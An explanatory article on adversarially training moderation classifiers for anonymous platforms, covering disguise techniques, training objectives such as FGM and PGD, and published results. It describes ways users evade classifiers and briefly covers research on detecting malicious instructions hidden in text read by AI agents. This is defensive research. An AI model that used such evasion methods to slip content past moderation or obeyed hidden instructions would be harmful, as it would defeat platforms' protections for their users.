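# Adversarial training of moderation classifiers on anonymous platforms: what it protects against and where it stops

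## What does a moderation classifier do, and what does anonymity change?

Online platforms receive more posts than people could read, so software sorts them first. A moderation classifier is a model that scores a post for a type of harm, such as hate speech or misleading content, so that the platform can remove, hide or review it. Developers train the model on thousands of posts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and it learns which patterns of wording go with each label.

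Some users respond to moderation by disguising what they write. They misspell an insult or bury it in pleasantries, so that readers still understand it but the classifier misses it. Adversarial training counters this by training the classifier on correctly labeled disguised posts, written by people or generated by software, alongside ordinary posts. On an anonymous platform, people post without a lasting, verified identity or can easily replace their account. How well adversarial training works there depends on what information the classifier has, which is often little more than the text.

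### From score to decision

Suppose somebody posts "You are a fool" on a forum that bans insults. The forum's software passes the text to a classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1, say 0.74. The forum removes posts that score above 0.9 and publishes those that score below 0.5 without further review. This post falls between the two thresholds, so it goes to a human moderator. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, describe tiered systems of this kind as common on modern platforms, in which an automated moderator screens every post and people may review the cases it cannot settle with confidence.

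Human review therefore helps only against disguises that leave the score high enough to trigger it. If a misspelling lowers the score from 0.74 to 0.6, the post still reaches a person, who will recognise the insult. If the score drops to 0.2, the forum publishes the post, and no moderator looks at it unless a reader complains.

Platforms implement this differently. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, filters chat before it appears on screen and replaces the offending part of a message with hash signs. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) found such masking in 88,273 of about two million chat messages recorded from four of its games, roughly 4%. On Reddit, a site made up of topic communities, volunteers do much of the reviewing. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) explains that posts reach their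 queue when users report them, when a rule-based tool called AutoModerator matches a forbidden pattern, or when the site's own spam filters flag them.

Reddit recently added an LLM moderator, a large language model that judges posts in place of a small purpose-built classifier. Its Rules Hub assesses whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule, whereas AutoModerator looks for particular words. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that volunteer moderators choose whether a suspected violation goes to review or is removed automatically. Reddit had tried the tool in more than 700 communities by August 2026 and planned a wider release later that year.

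### Two kinds of error

No threshold separates harmful from harmless posts perfectly. The invented counts below show one classifier at three thresholds on 1,000 posts, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, left alone | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 140 | 760 | 92% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 860 | 80% | 67% |
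| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 890 | 60% | 86% |

Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier catches, which is 80 of 100 in the middle row. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, which is 80 of 120 in the same row. The other 40 flagged posts are harmless, so they are false positives. All three rows use the same model with different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 12 more harmful posts but adds 100 false positives. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 flags 30 fewer harmless posts but misses 20 more harmful ones.

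Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The F1 scores for the three rows are 0.55, 0.73 and 0.71. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) sets its thresholds where F1 is highest on the training data. That is sensible for comparing models, but a platform has no particular reason to do the same. Wrongly deleted posts may matter far more on a forum for abuse survivors than in a children's game.

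Precision also depends on how common harmful posts are. If only 10 posts in 1,000 are harmful, the same classifier at the 0.5 threshold flags about 8 of them along with about 44 harmless posts, and precision falls from 67% to about 15%.

These measures all describe clean data, meaning posts that nobody has altered to avoid detection. An adversarial example is a post altered so that people still understand it but the classifier gets it wrong, and the alteration is called the perturbation. The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of previously caught posts that get through after alteration. If users rewrite the 80 harmful posts that the classifier caught at 0.5 and 28 now pass, the attack success rate is 28 ÷ 80, or 35%.

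Attack success rate can mislead because it counts only posts the classifier caught before they were altered. A second classifier might catch only 40 of the 100 harmful posts at first and lose 10 of those to rewriting. Its attack success rate is 25%, which looks better than the first classifier's, but it now misses 70 harmful posts, while the first misses 48. Recall on the altered posts is therefore useful as well, and *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) lists both attack success rate and after-attack classification scores as common measures. Attack success rate also depends on the classifier's threshold. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a re-run of an earlier test of hate speech detectors, an altered post counts as evading once its score falls below a cut-off specific to each detector. A lower cut-off makes evasion harder, because the perturbation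 must push the score further down, but it also produces more false positives.

A disguise also works only if people can still understand the post, and researchers do not always check this. Kurita and her co-authors asked ten people to rate 200 comments in original or altered form and found no significant difference in perceived toxicity. For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) took misspellings that people had used on social media, put them into other comments, and asked crowd workers to judge the results. The workers accepted 1,339 of 1,707 sentences, about 78%. Rejection was most common for words with missing letters or substituted symbols, at more than 30%. An attack success rate measured without any such check probably overstates the danger.

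### How people disguise a post

Perturbations fall into six broad classes, and the mild insult from before can pass through all of them.

| Class | What changes | "You are a fool" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Letters within a word | "You are a f00l" |
| Word boundaries | Spacing or punctuation | "You are a fo ol" |
| Word choice | One word gives way to another | "You are a nincompoop" |
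| Added harmless text | Innocent words around the insult | "You are a fool. What a sunny day, and what a lovely garden" |
| Full rewording | The whole sentence | "Thinking was never your strong suit" |
| Coded meaning | Nothing visible; a common word carries a private sense | "You are a real teapot", among people who use "teapot" for a fool |

Users can combine these classes of disguise, and languages differ in how much room they leave for each. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, collected disguised Korean posts from travel and map review sites and sorted them by mechanism: similar sound, similar look, another script or language, shuffled syllables and spacing, and inserted symbols. They then applied these mechanisms to ordinary sentences. A multilingual classifier trained conventionally on undisguised Korean text scored an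 F1 of 95.1 on the plain sentences and 53.7 on the disguised versions. Each disguised sentence combined two to four mechanisms, which may be more than most users bother with, so the drop is best read as a stress test result.

Some users evade moderation by splitting a thought across several messages. Kaushik and Hasan saw this among 94 Roblox users whose messages the filter had already masked, along with code words, number-for-letter swaps and respellings. A classifier that scores each message separately cannot catch a split thought, because no single message gives it away.

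Evidence from one Chinese community suggests that misspelling is not the main problem, although much of the research concerns it. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examines fans of otome games, which are romance stories in game form, on the microblogging service Weibo. Nearly 40% of the toxic passages there used some variation on plain wording. Community slang and memes accounted for 26.5% of all toxic passages, abbreviations for 6.6%, and characters that sound or look alike for only 5.0%. However, people use slang to belong as well as to hide. Researchers who collect posts from a live platform can also count only what its filters left up, so disguise is probably rarer among everything people wrote than among the posts that remained.

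Coded language is the hardest kind of content to classify for a model that reads one post at a time, because the words are ordinary. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) studied expressions that sound innocent to a wide audience but carry a second, often hateful meaning for a few. Harmful content containing these expressions escaped toxicity detectors, and GPT-3, the language model they tested, varied widely in how well it recognised them. Models several generations newer surely know more code words, but knowing that "teapot" can mean a fool doesn't show whether a particular writer meant it that way. To judge that, a moderator would want to know who is speaking, and to whom.

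### What anonymity takes away

On a service with lasting accounts, moderators can judge a questionable post partly by what else the author has written, how others received it, whom the author talks to and whether anyone has warned them before. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 Reddit moderators and found that most regularly leave the review queue to check the surrounding conversation, the user's history and past moderation decisions. Lasting accounts also make bans more effective, because a banned user can lose a reputation built over years and contact with friends on the site. Where users can easily create new identities, bans have little effect, and moderation depends more on judging the text itself.

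Anonymity comes in degrees, and each leaves different signals. 4chan, an English-language image board, is close to fully anonymous. Visitors cannot register, most posts appear under the name "Anonymous", and old threads vanish as new ones arrive. Posters can attach a code to prove that two messages share an author, but few readers expect it. Moderators are otherwise left with the post, its thread and any technical traces the server keeps, such as a network address, which one person can change and many people can share. Volunteers delete posts, but outsiders learn little about how they decide. In March 2026 Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, fined the company £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal material on the site, and a further £20,000 for not explaining in its terms of service how it protects users from such material, according to the regulator's *4chan fined £450,000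 for not protecting children from online pornography*.

Anonymous platforms can still moderate extensively. Jodel is an app that shows people unsigned posts from others nearby. From July to December 2025, in data that include Saudi Arabia, it counted 675,077 reports of discrimination and violence and 475,876 enforcement actions in that category, and took an average of 31 minutes to resolve a case (Jodel, 2026). These figures don't cover what its automated models did, and precision can't be calculated from them because several reports can concern the same post.

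Reddit is in the middle because its users have pseudonyms. A username need not match a legal name, but it persists and builds up a record of posts and votes that moderators can check when reviewing an item. Reddit monitors accounts as well as content. Chen (2026) reports in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* that the company checks accounts from creation, requires suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human is behind them, and acts on hate and violence in under five seconds.

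The same site also has throwaway accounts, a weaker kind of identity that users open for one occasion and then abandon. These accounts have a name but almost no history. Guo and Caine (2025), in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, compared them with ordinary accounts in 2019 public moderation logs from 340 communities. After controlling for the community's activity, the sensitivity of its subject and whether the item was a post or a comment, they found that the odds of removal were 71.5% higher for throwaways. They also read a sample of the removed content and judged that it had broken the rules.

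That result is based on 106 log entries from throwaways, 48 of them removals, in communities that had volunteered to publish their logs. Guo and Caine identified throwaways by a username or remark that announced them. Someone who opens a new account to evade a filter has every reason not to announce it, so the study may have counted such accounts as ordinary ones. Many throwaways belong to people who want to discuss illness or abuse anonymously, so Guo and Caine argue for better moderation rather than a ban on such accounts.

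### Where the training posts come from

If a classifier has to rely mostly on text, it matters whose text it was trained on. The best-known public datasets come from Wikipedia and Twitter. Jigsaw 2018, named after the Google unit behind it, holds about 215,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Crowd workers labeled them for toxicity, threats, insults and similar categories. OffensEval 2019 consists of 13,240 tweets, and the Davidson set, another standard collection, is also made up of tweets. Jigsaw released a larger dataset of nearly two million comments in 2019. Ye and colleagues trace it to Civil Comments, a commenting platform, though it is sometimes listed as Wikipedia text, as it is by Kurita and colleagues.

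About 9.5% of the Jigsaw 2018 comments are labeled toxic, and 33% of the OffensEval tweets are labeled offensive. On a platform where harmful posts are rarer than in its test data, a classifier's precision will be lower than its test score suggests, for the reason given in the worked example above.

A second gap is that these datasets contain few examples of deliberate disguise. Kurita and colleagues point out that people wrote the comments with no toxicity filter in place, so they had no reason to hide anything. Most of their misspellings are accidental. Adversarial training is meant to give the classifier the missing examples.

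Anonymous boards also differ in slang, subject and tone, but no published test seems to have measured how well a moderation classifier withstands perturbations on their posts. The closest study is *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Bermudez-Villalva, Mehrnezhad and Toreini, 2025). It applied existing models, including Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's comments, to posts from 4chan's politics board and identified 11.2% of the dataset as containing hate. That figure leaves out any hateful posts disguised well enough for the models to miss.

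## How is a classifier trained against disguised posts?

Developers have to produce the disguised posts that public datasets lack. Even a short post has more possible disguises than anyone could store, so adversarial training uses the one that the current classifier handles worst.

### The objective

A classifier contains adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, and training chooses the weights that make a quantity called the loss small. The loss is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. If it gives a harmful post a probability p of being harmful, the usual loss is −ln p, which is 0.31 at p = 0.73 and 0.75 at p = 0.47. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over posts as people wrote them. In adversarial training, an imaginary opponent rewrites each post first:

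    min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of L(θ, x′, yᵢ) ]

θ is the full set of weights, N the number of training posts, xᵢ one post and yᵢ its label. S(xᵢ) is the set of variants that the opponent may use, and L is the loss. The part in brackets finds, for each post, the allowed variant with the highest loss. The outer part then chooses the weights for which the average of these worst losses is lowest. The label never changes, since a disguised insult is still an insult.

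Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) state the objective in this form for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and Omar and Mohaisen (2022) state the same one for hate speech detection in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*. The objective is appealing because a low loss on the worst variant in S guarantees that no variant in S can fool the classifier. The guarantee doesn't cover variants outside S, so the protection depends heavily on how developers define that set. For images, they usually include every picture in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A moderation team would like S to contain every rewording that readers would still take as the same insult, but nobody can list all of those. Practical methods instead use a set that software can search.

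Training then alternates between the two parts. The software keeps the weights fixed while it searches for variants the classifier handles badly, then adjusts the weights using those variants. The search rarely finds the worst variant, and people often cut it short to save time. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a search that ends far from the worst variant can give a misleading direction for adjusting the weights.

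Most developers also keep the original posts in the mixture. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, control the proportions with a single number, α:

    α × (loss on altered posts) + (1 − α) × (loss on original posts)

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training. The detector looks for malicious instructions hidden in text that AI agents read, rather than abuse, but the training problem is much the same. Adversarial training alters only the malicious sentences, which makes sense for moderation too, because people who write harmless posts have no reason to disguise them. No single α was best for every task. On simulated banking tasks, a large value improved security with almost no loss of usefulness, while on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub it improved security little and made the agent noticeably less useful. A platform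 would probably have to tune α on its own posts.

### Why text makes the search hard

Software that attacks an image classifier can darken a pixel by 1%, check whether the loss rises, and then darken it a little more. Text can't be changed this gradually, because no word lies halfway between "fool" and "nincompoop", so the software has no gradient to follow and must move from one whole text to another.

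Even a short post can be reworded in an enormous number of ways. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) gives the number of variants as (M + 1)^N − 1 for a text of N words with M possible substitutes for each. A twenty-word post with five substitutes per word has about 3.7 quadrillion variants, not counting misspellings or added sentences.

The variant must also keep the original's meaning. Slightly darkening a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows, but changing a single word can turn an insult into a compliment, which makes the label wrong. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, thought it unclear how to build altered texts that reliably keep their label without human judges, because a word's meaning depends on its context. Developers now use language models for much of that judging, though the models also make mistakes.

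Developers commonly get around these difficulties in two ways. They can search among real texts and accept a variant that the classifier handles badly, even if it isn't the worst one, or they can leave the text unchanged and alter the numbers the classifier converts it into.

### Generating altered posts

*TextAttack* (2020), an open-source toolkit for attacking language classifiers, divides a generator of altered texts into a goal function, a transformation, constraints and a search method. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues used the same four parts in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) to build ToxicTrap, a generator for testing and retraining toxicity classifiers.

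| Part | What it settles | In ToxicTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | When an alteration counts as a success | A harmful post that the classifier had caught now passes as harmless |
| Transformation | Which alterations are available | Changes to characters, and words of similar meaning |
| Constraints | Which results to reject | Too many words changed, too little similarity to the original, or a different part of speech |
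| Search | What to try, and in what order | Words with the most influence on the score come first |

A classifier with several labels can mark one comment as an insult, a threat and an obscenity at once. If an attack removes only one of those labels, the platform will still flag the comment. ToxicTrap therefore counts an attack as successful only when the classifier applies none of the harmful labels and labels the comment benign.

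The constraints replace a human reader's judgment. ToxicTrap changes at most 10% of the words, requires a similarity score of at least 0.84 from a separate model that compares sentences, and applies the part-of-speech rule. These tests are rough because two sentences can be similar in topic and grammar while only one is an insult, so some failures always get through.

How thoroughly the generator should search depends on how much computation the search takes, which Bespalov and colleagues measured by counting queries to the classifier. Their preferred method ranks words once and works down the list. On a classifier of Jigsaw comments, it succeeded with 99.3% of posts after about 48 queries each. A broader search that tracked several candidates at once reached 99.7% after about 659, which hardly justified the extra queries. On a classifier of tweets, however, the quick method succeeded with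 72% of posts and the broader one with 90%, so a developer who trained on the quick method's output would miss many variants that fool the model.

Retraining with such a generator goes roughly as follows.

1. Developers train a classifier on ordinary labelled posts.
2. They collect the harmful posts that it catches.
3. The generator alters each one until the classifier passes it or the search runs out of options.
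4. Filters or human reviewers throw out results that no longer read as harmful.
5. Developers add the rest to the original data, labelled as harmful, and train again.

For example, the insult "You are a fool" could be changed to "You are a nincompoop". If the classifier misses the new version, it is added to the training data and labeled as an insult. "You are a genius" may also pass the classifier, but step 4 should remove it because it isn't an insult.

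The mix of training examples varies between studies. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) used three ordinary examples for each altered one. Bespalov and colleagues compared retraining on examples from one generator with retraining on examples from five. People can also write the altered posts themselves, which is slower but adds disguises that no generator produces.

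This procedure only approximates the objective. The altered posts are hard for the classifier to detect with its old weights, but once the weights change, other variants may be harder. Developers could repeat steps 2 to 5 after every round, but they usually generate the examples once. Liu and colleagues simplified the procedure further in 2026 by having a large language model paraphrase the malicious text without consulting the detector, so their method has a transformation but no search. Its paraphrases are weaker than those of an attacker who adapts to the detector, but they take much less computation to produce.

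### Shifting the numbers instead

Before a neural network can process a word, it looks up a list of numbers for it, called an embedding. Unlike words, embeddings can change by tiny amounts. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used this to bring the method from images to text. They calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move the embeddings a fixed distance that way:

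    shift = ε × g ÷ ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖ its length, and ε the distance the developer allows. Researchers call this one-step version the fast gradient method, or FGM.

Suppose a toy classifier describes a post by two numbers, the first for insulting wording and the second for friendly wording, and has the weights (2, −1). The post (0.6, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.0. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a probability of 0.73, so with a threshold of 0.5 the platform flags the post.

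The post is harmful, so its loss rises fastest in the direction opposite to the weights. The weights have length √5, so a shift of length 0.5 in that direction is (−0.45, 0.22). The post moves to (0.15, 0.42). Its new score is 2 × 0.15 − 0.42 = −0.12, which gives a probability of 0.47, below the threshold.

Retraining keeps the label "harmful" for the shifted point and adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. Each weight changes by the step size × (1 − p) × the matching number in the shifted point. The step size here is 2, far larger than in real training, so that the effect of a single step is visible. The weights change by 2 × 0.53 × (0.15, 0.42), or about (0.16, 0.45), which brings them to (2.16, −0.55). The middle row of the table shows the result of an equally large step on the post as written.

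| Weights | Probability, post as written | Probability after the worst shift of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), at the start | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| (2.32, −0.89), after a step on the post as written | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| (2.16, −0.55), after a step on the shifted point | 0.77 | 0.52 |

Both steps make the classifier more confident about the original post, but only training on the shifted point keeps the post above the threshold when the opponent tries again. The ordinary step mostly raises the weight on insulting wording. This lengthens the weight vector, and the worst shift lowers the score by ε times that length, so part of the gain is lost. The adversarial step nearly halves the amount by which friendly wording lowers the score, so adding pleasantries does less to disguise an insult.

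The new weights also raise the probability for a harmless post at (0.2, 0.6) from 0.45 to 0.53, which makes it a false positive. Real training includes harmless posts as well, and they pull the weights back.

For a linear classifier like this one, a single step finds the exact worst case. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) covers that setting in general, with a separate limit on the shift for each training example. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input shifts, so one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps, recalculates the gradient each time, and moves the result back within ε whenever it goes too far. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were very similar. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based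 method would do much better.

FreeLB is related to PGD but takes less computation. Each PGD step already requires a calculation through the whole network, which can also give the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. PGD training discards these intermediate gradients. FreeLB averages them over all K steps and updates the weights once, so the classifier learns from K shifted versions of each post instead of one.

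Virtual adversarial training needs no labels, so a platform could use its many unlabelled posts. It finds the small shift that most changes the classifier's prediction and penalises that change. Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu (2021), in *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, tried it on a contest task of marking the words that make a comment toxic, adding 20,000 unlabelled Jigsaw comments. Their F1 score with the language model BERT rose from 62.3% to 64.6%. It is hard to tell how much of the gain was luck in tuning, because in a related model a small change in the balance between the ordinary and adversarial losses moved the score by 1.6 points.

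All these methods need a sensible ε, but training can fail even with one. Furniturewala and Zubiaga applied FGM to BERT on Jigsaw comments and, after each pass through the data, tested it on comments with substituted words. Accuracy on these altered comments fell from 43% after the third pass to 11% after the fourth, while accuracy on ordinary comments fell only from 95.0% to 94.6%. Developers who checked only accuracy on ordinary comments would have missed the collapse. This did not occur on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups.

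### A shift is not a disguise

The shifted point in the worked example is a pair of numbers that may not correspond to any post. The same is true of real embeddings, because a vocabulary occupies a limited number of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a shift normally ends up in the empty space between them. Miyato and colleagues did not offer their method as a defence, because the shifted embedding "does not map to any word" and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embeddings. They wanted a better classifier for ordinary text, and virtual adversarial training lowered the error rate on film reviews from 7.4% to 5.9%.

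Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of difference in meaning. In the embeddings that Miyato and colleagues trained without adversarial shifts, "bad" was among the ten words nearest to "good", since both words fit the same sentences. A small shift can therefore reverse a word's meaning. Conversely, a misspelling that readers barely notice may break a word into unfamiliar pieces whose embeddings lie far outside the permitted distance ε. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues call an opponent who moves embeddings strictly stronger than one who edits text, because the first can make changes that no text allows, but this is true only when the text edits stay within ε.

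Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, tried to close the gap by allowing shifts only towards existing words. For each word they considered its ten or so nearest neighbours, so that a person could read the shift as a substitution. The shift still stops partway to the neighbour, and some neighbours have the wrong meaning. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's test attack shifts the embeddings and then replaces each with the nearest real word. In one example it made the classifier switch to "non-toxic" by changing "observations" to "terms", an edit few people trying to hide an insult would think of. The attack left the insult at the end of the sentence unchanged.

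Newer evidence suggests that embedding shifts can help a classifier against real disguises, even though the shifted points match no text. Liu and colleagues trained their detector with shifts and, separately, with paraphrases from a language model, and tested each version against attacks that adapted to it. The two versions balanced security and usefulness almost equally well, with a slight advantage for the paraphrases. The result may not transfer to moderation, because they shifted the representation of whole sentences rather than single words, and their attackers hid instructions rather than abuse.

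### What the methods cost

The main computation in training is the pass, which runs a post through the network and calculates gradients on the way back. The table gives the number of passes per post in each round of training.

| Method | Passes per post |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| FGM | 2 |
| PGD with K steps | K + 1 |
| FreeLB with K steps | K |
| Generated posts | 1, plus 1 for each altered copy, after a separate search |

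Zhu, Cheng and colleagues estimated that PGD takes roughly ten times as long to run as ordinary training, which they considered catastrophic for large language models. FreeLB is only a little faster. In July 2026, a team in a logical reasoning contest dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that a lighter method had given an identical score on the smaller model without multiplying the training time.

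When a classifier is trained on generated posts, most of the time goes into generating them. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) reports that ToxicTrap's 20 variants needed about 30 hours to attack the fewer than 9,000 toxic comments in a Jigsaw test set. At the same speed, attacking the roughly 71,000 in the matching training set would take around ten days, and the examples would start to become outdated as soon as the classifier's weights changed. The time required is a good reason to generate the examples only once, and other developers can train on the resulting file without running any attacks.

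### When the examples are poor

A stored file of altered posts is poor training data if its labels are wrong. *TaeBench* gives the example of a comment about "idiots" who post examples of their "stupidity". The generator changed these words to "organisations" and "achievements". The classifier rightly called the result harmless, but the generator recorded this as a successful attack and the comment kept its toxic label. A classifier that trains on enough such errors learns to associate "achievements" with abuse. Clumsy text is also a problem, because the classifier may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of those found in people's posts.

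Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues examined how common the problem is by running 25 variants of six published attack methods against three classifiers. They collected 936,742 altered comments and tweets and removed the bad ones in four steps. After each step, human annotators rated a random sample of 200.

| Stage | Examples left | Toxic, according to annotators | Natural, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
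| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Without duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Without poor grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Without unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Without non-toxic text | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Nearly half of the raw output consisted of duplicates. Around one example in nine was no longer toxic, which would mean more than 100,000 wrong labels in the raw file. Only the last of the four steps reduced this share. It kept an example only if a fine-tuned classifier and Mistral 7B both called it toxic. Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, judged correctly 76% of the time, and today's language models would very likely do better. Samples of 200 leave a margin of error of several points, so the rise in the share of toxic examples from 88.5% to 94.2% is probable but not certain. The filter may also be biased, because it discards harmful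 posts that are subtle enough to get past both models, and the classifier needs to be trained on such posts.

The evidence that filtering helps is weaker than one would expect. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues trained two classifiers on filtered examples and, separately, on an equal number of unfiltered ones. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, missed 14.6% of altered toxic comments after filtered training and 16.6% after unfiltered training. Detoxify missed 23.3% and 22.9%, so filtering brought no gain. On ordinary comments, filtering raised the F1 score from 79.2 to 80.4 for DistilBERT and from 82.6 to 82.8 for Detoxify, but both still scored lower than when trained without any altered examples (81.4 and 84.0). The altered test comments had passed the same filter, which if anything favoured the filtered training data. Wrong labels seem to do only modest harm at a rate of one in nine.

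A mixture in which every altered example was toxic did more damage to Detoxify. With such a mixture, a classifier could lower its loss by treating signs of alteration as signs of abuse. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues checked this with harmless comments that software had altered until a classifier flagged them. Detoxify wrongly flagged 1.6% of these before adversarial training and 23% after training on the filtered examples. Adding altered harmless comments to the training data, repeated often enough to balance the toxic ones, reduced this to 4%. DistilBERT wrongly flagged 56% before adversarial training and 53% after training on the balanced mixture.

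## How much does it help against disguises it was trained on, and at what cost?

The most favourable test of adversarial training uses the same kinds of alteration on the test posts as on the training posts. For example, a forum whose users write digits in place of letters might retrain its classifier on posts with such swaps and check whether it catches new ones. Results of such experiments have ranged from full recovery of the lost performance to no gain. The loss of accuracy on undisguised posts also varies, from none to the point where a classifier flags more than one in eleven harmless comments. Much of the variation depends on how the classifier divides text into units and which posts the developers disguised.

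### What the classifier can recognise again

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) ran the broadest early experiment, in *All You Need is "Love"*. They rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier research and altered the hateful test posts in six ways: typos, digits in place of letters, extra spaces inside words, no spaces at all, and two kinds of harmless words added at the end. To retrain against one of these alterations, they added an altered copy of every training post, hateful or not, which doubled the training data. They measured the F1 score for hateful posts. The classifiers are older than BERT and few platforms would choose them today, but they show clearly why training works against some disguises and not others.

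Five of the seven classifiers read whole words. A word-based classifier has a fixed vocabulary, taken from its training data, and replaces every word outside it with the same "unknown" marker. If "fool" is in the vocabulary but "f00l" is not, "You are a f00l" loses its insult before the classifier calculates anything. Retraining adds "f00l", which occurs mostly in insults, to the vocabulary. The swap always replaced a given letter with the same digit, so each word had only one disguised form, which had usually appeared in the training data. One word-based network, trained on about 16,000 tweets, had an F1 of 0.76 on hateful posts as written and 0.09 after the swap, which retraining raised to 0.77.

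When the spaces were removed from posts, all five classifiers scored at most 0.01 before retraining and at most 0.02 after it. Each post becomes one long "word", such as "Youareafool", which the classifier treats as a single unknown marker. Retraining adds such strings to the vocabulary, but each string helps only if somebody posts exactly the same sentence again. Retraining helps more against typos and extra spaces, but only partly, because each word has several disguised forms and the training copies cover only some of those in the test. An eight-letter word, for example, has seven places for an extra space.

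The other two classifiers use runs of one to five characters instead of words. "Youareafool" still contains "fool", so they can learn to handle missing spaces. The table compares one classifier of each type.

| Alteration of the hateful posts | Word-based network, F1 before retraining | After | Character-based classifier, F1 before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | – | 0.75 | – |
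| Typos | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Digits for letters | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Extra spaces | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| No spaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common words added | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Words typical of harmless posts added | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Extra spaces did not hurt the character-based classifier, and retraining it against them lowered its score from 0.75 to 0.71. Defending against a disguise that doesn't work can therefore make things slightly worse. Gröndahl and colleagues report no scores on unaltered posts after retraining, so their results show how much retraining helps against disguises without showing whether it makes the classifier worse on ordinary posts.

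Newer language models avoid the unknown marker by breaking an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces that are in their vocabulary. The classifier then gets some information about a disguised word, but the pieces may have little to do with the original. Kurita and colleagues point out that, with embeddings built from parts of words, the same swap of two letters changes different words in quite different ways. The classifier therefore can't learn a single pattern for the swap and has to be trained on many disguised words individually.

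### How much detection comes back

Kurita and colleagues measured how much four classifiers recovered after retraining, including BERT and two that use older embeddings, fastText and ELMo. They imitated a user who cannot see the platform's model but can download public data. They used a separate dataset to list 50,000 words associated with toxic comments. They scrambled or misspelled those words in the test comments, or replaced letters with look-alikes, and added harmless phrases repeated from the same comment. They altered the training comments in the same way for retraining. The table gives recall, in percent.

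| Classifier | Jigsaw, as written | Jigsaw, altered | Jigsaw, altered, after retraining | OffensEval, as written | OffensEval, altered | OffensEval, altered, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.2 | 34.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 40.8 |
| fastText | 90.2 | 48.5 | 64.3 | 63.3 | 35.0 | 54.0 |
| ELMo | 88.7 | 56.9 | 69.6 | 59.6 | 35.0 | 57.9 |
| BERT | 91.4 | 60.4 | 76.5 | 72.1 | 34.2 | 44.6 |

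On Jigsaw, adversarial training restored about half of the recall BERT had lost. The classifiers ranked in the same order after the training as before it, which Kurita and colleagues took to suggest that adversarial training works well only when a classifier's representation of text is already fairly robust. This pattern did not hold on the OffensEval tweets, where ELMo regained nearly all of its lost recall and BERT only about a quarter. BERT tended to label those tweets harmless, which kept its precision high and its recall low.

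The altered characters caused most of the drop in BERT's recall. The added phrases alone cut it only from 91.4% to 88.2% on Jigsaw, and retraining brought it back to 90.4%.

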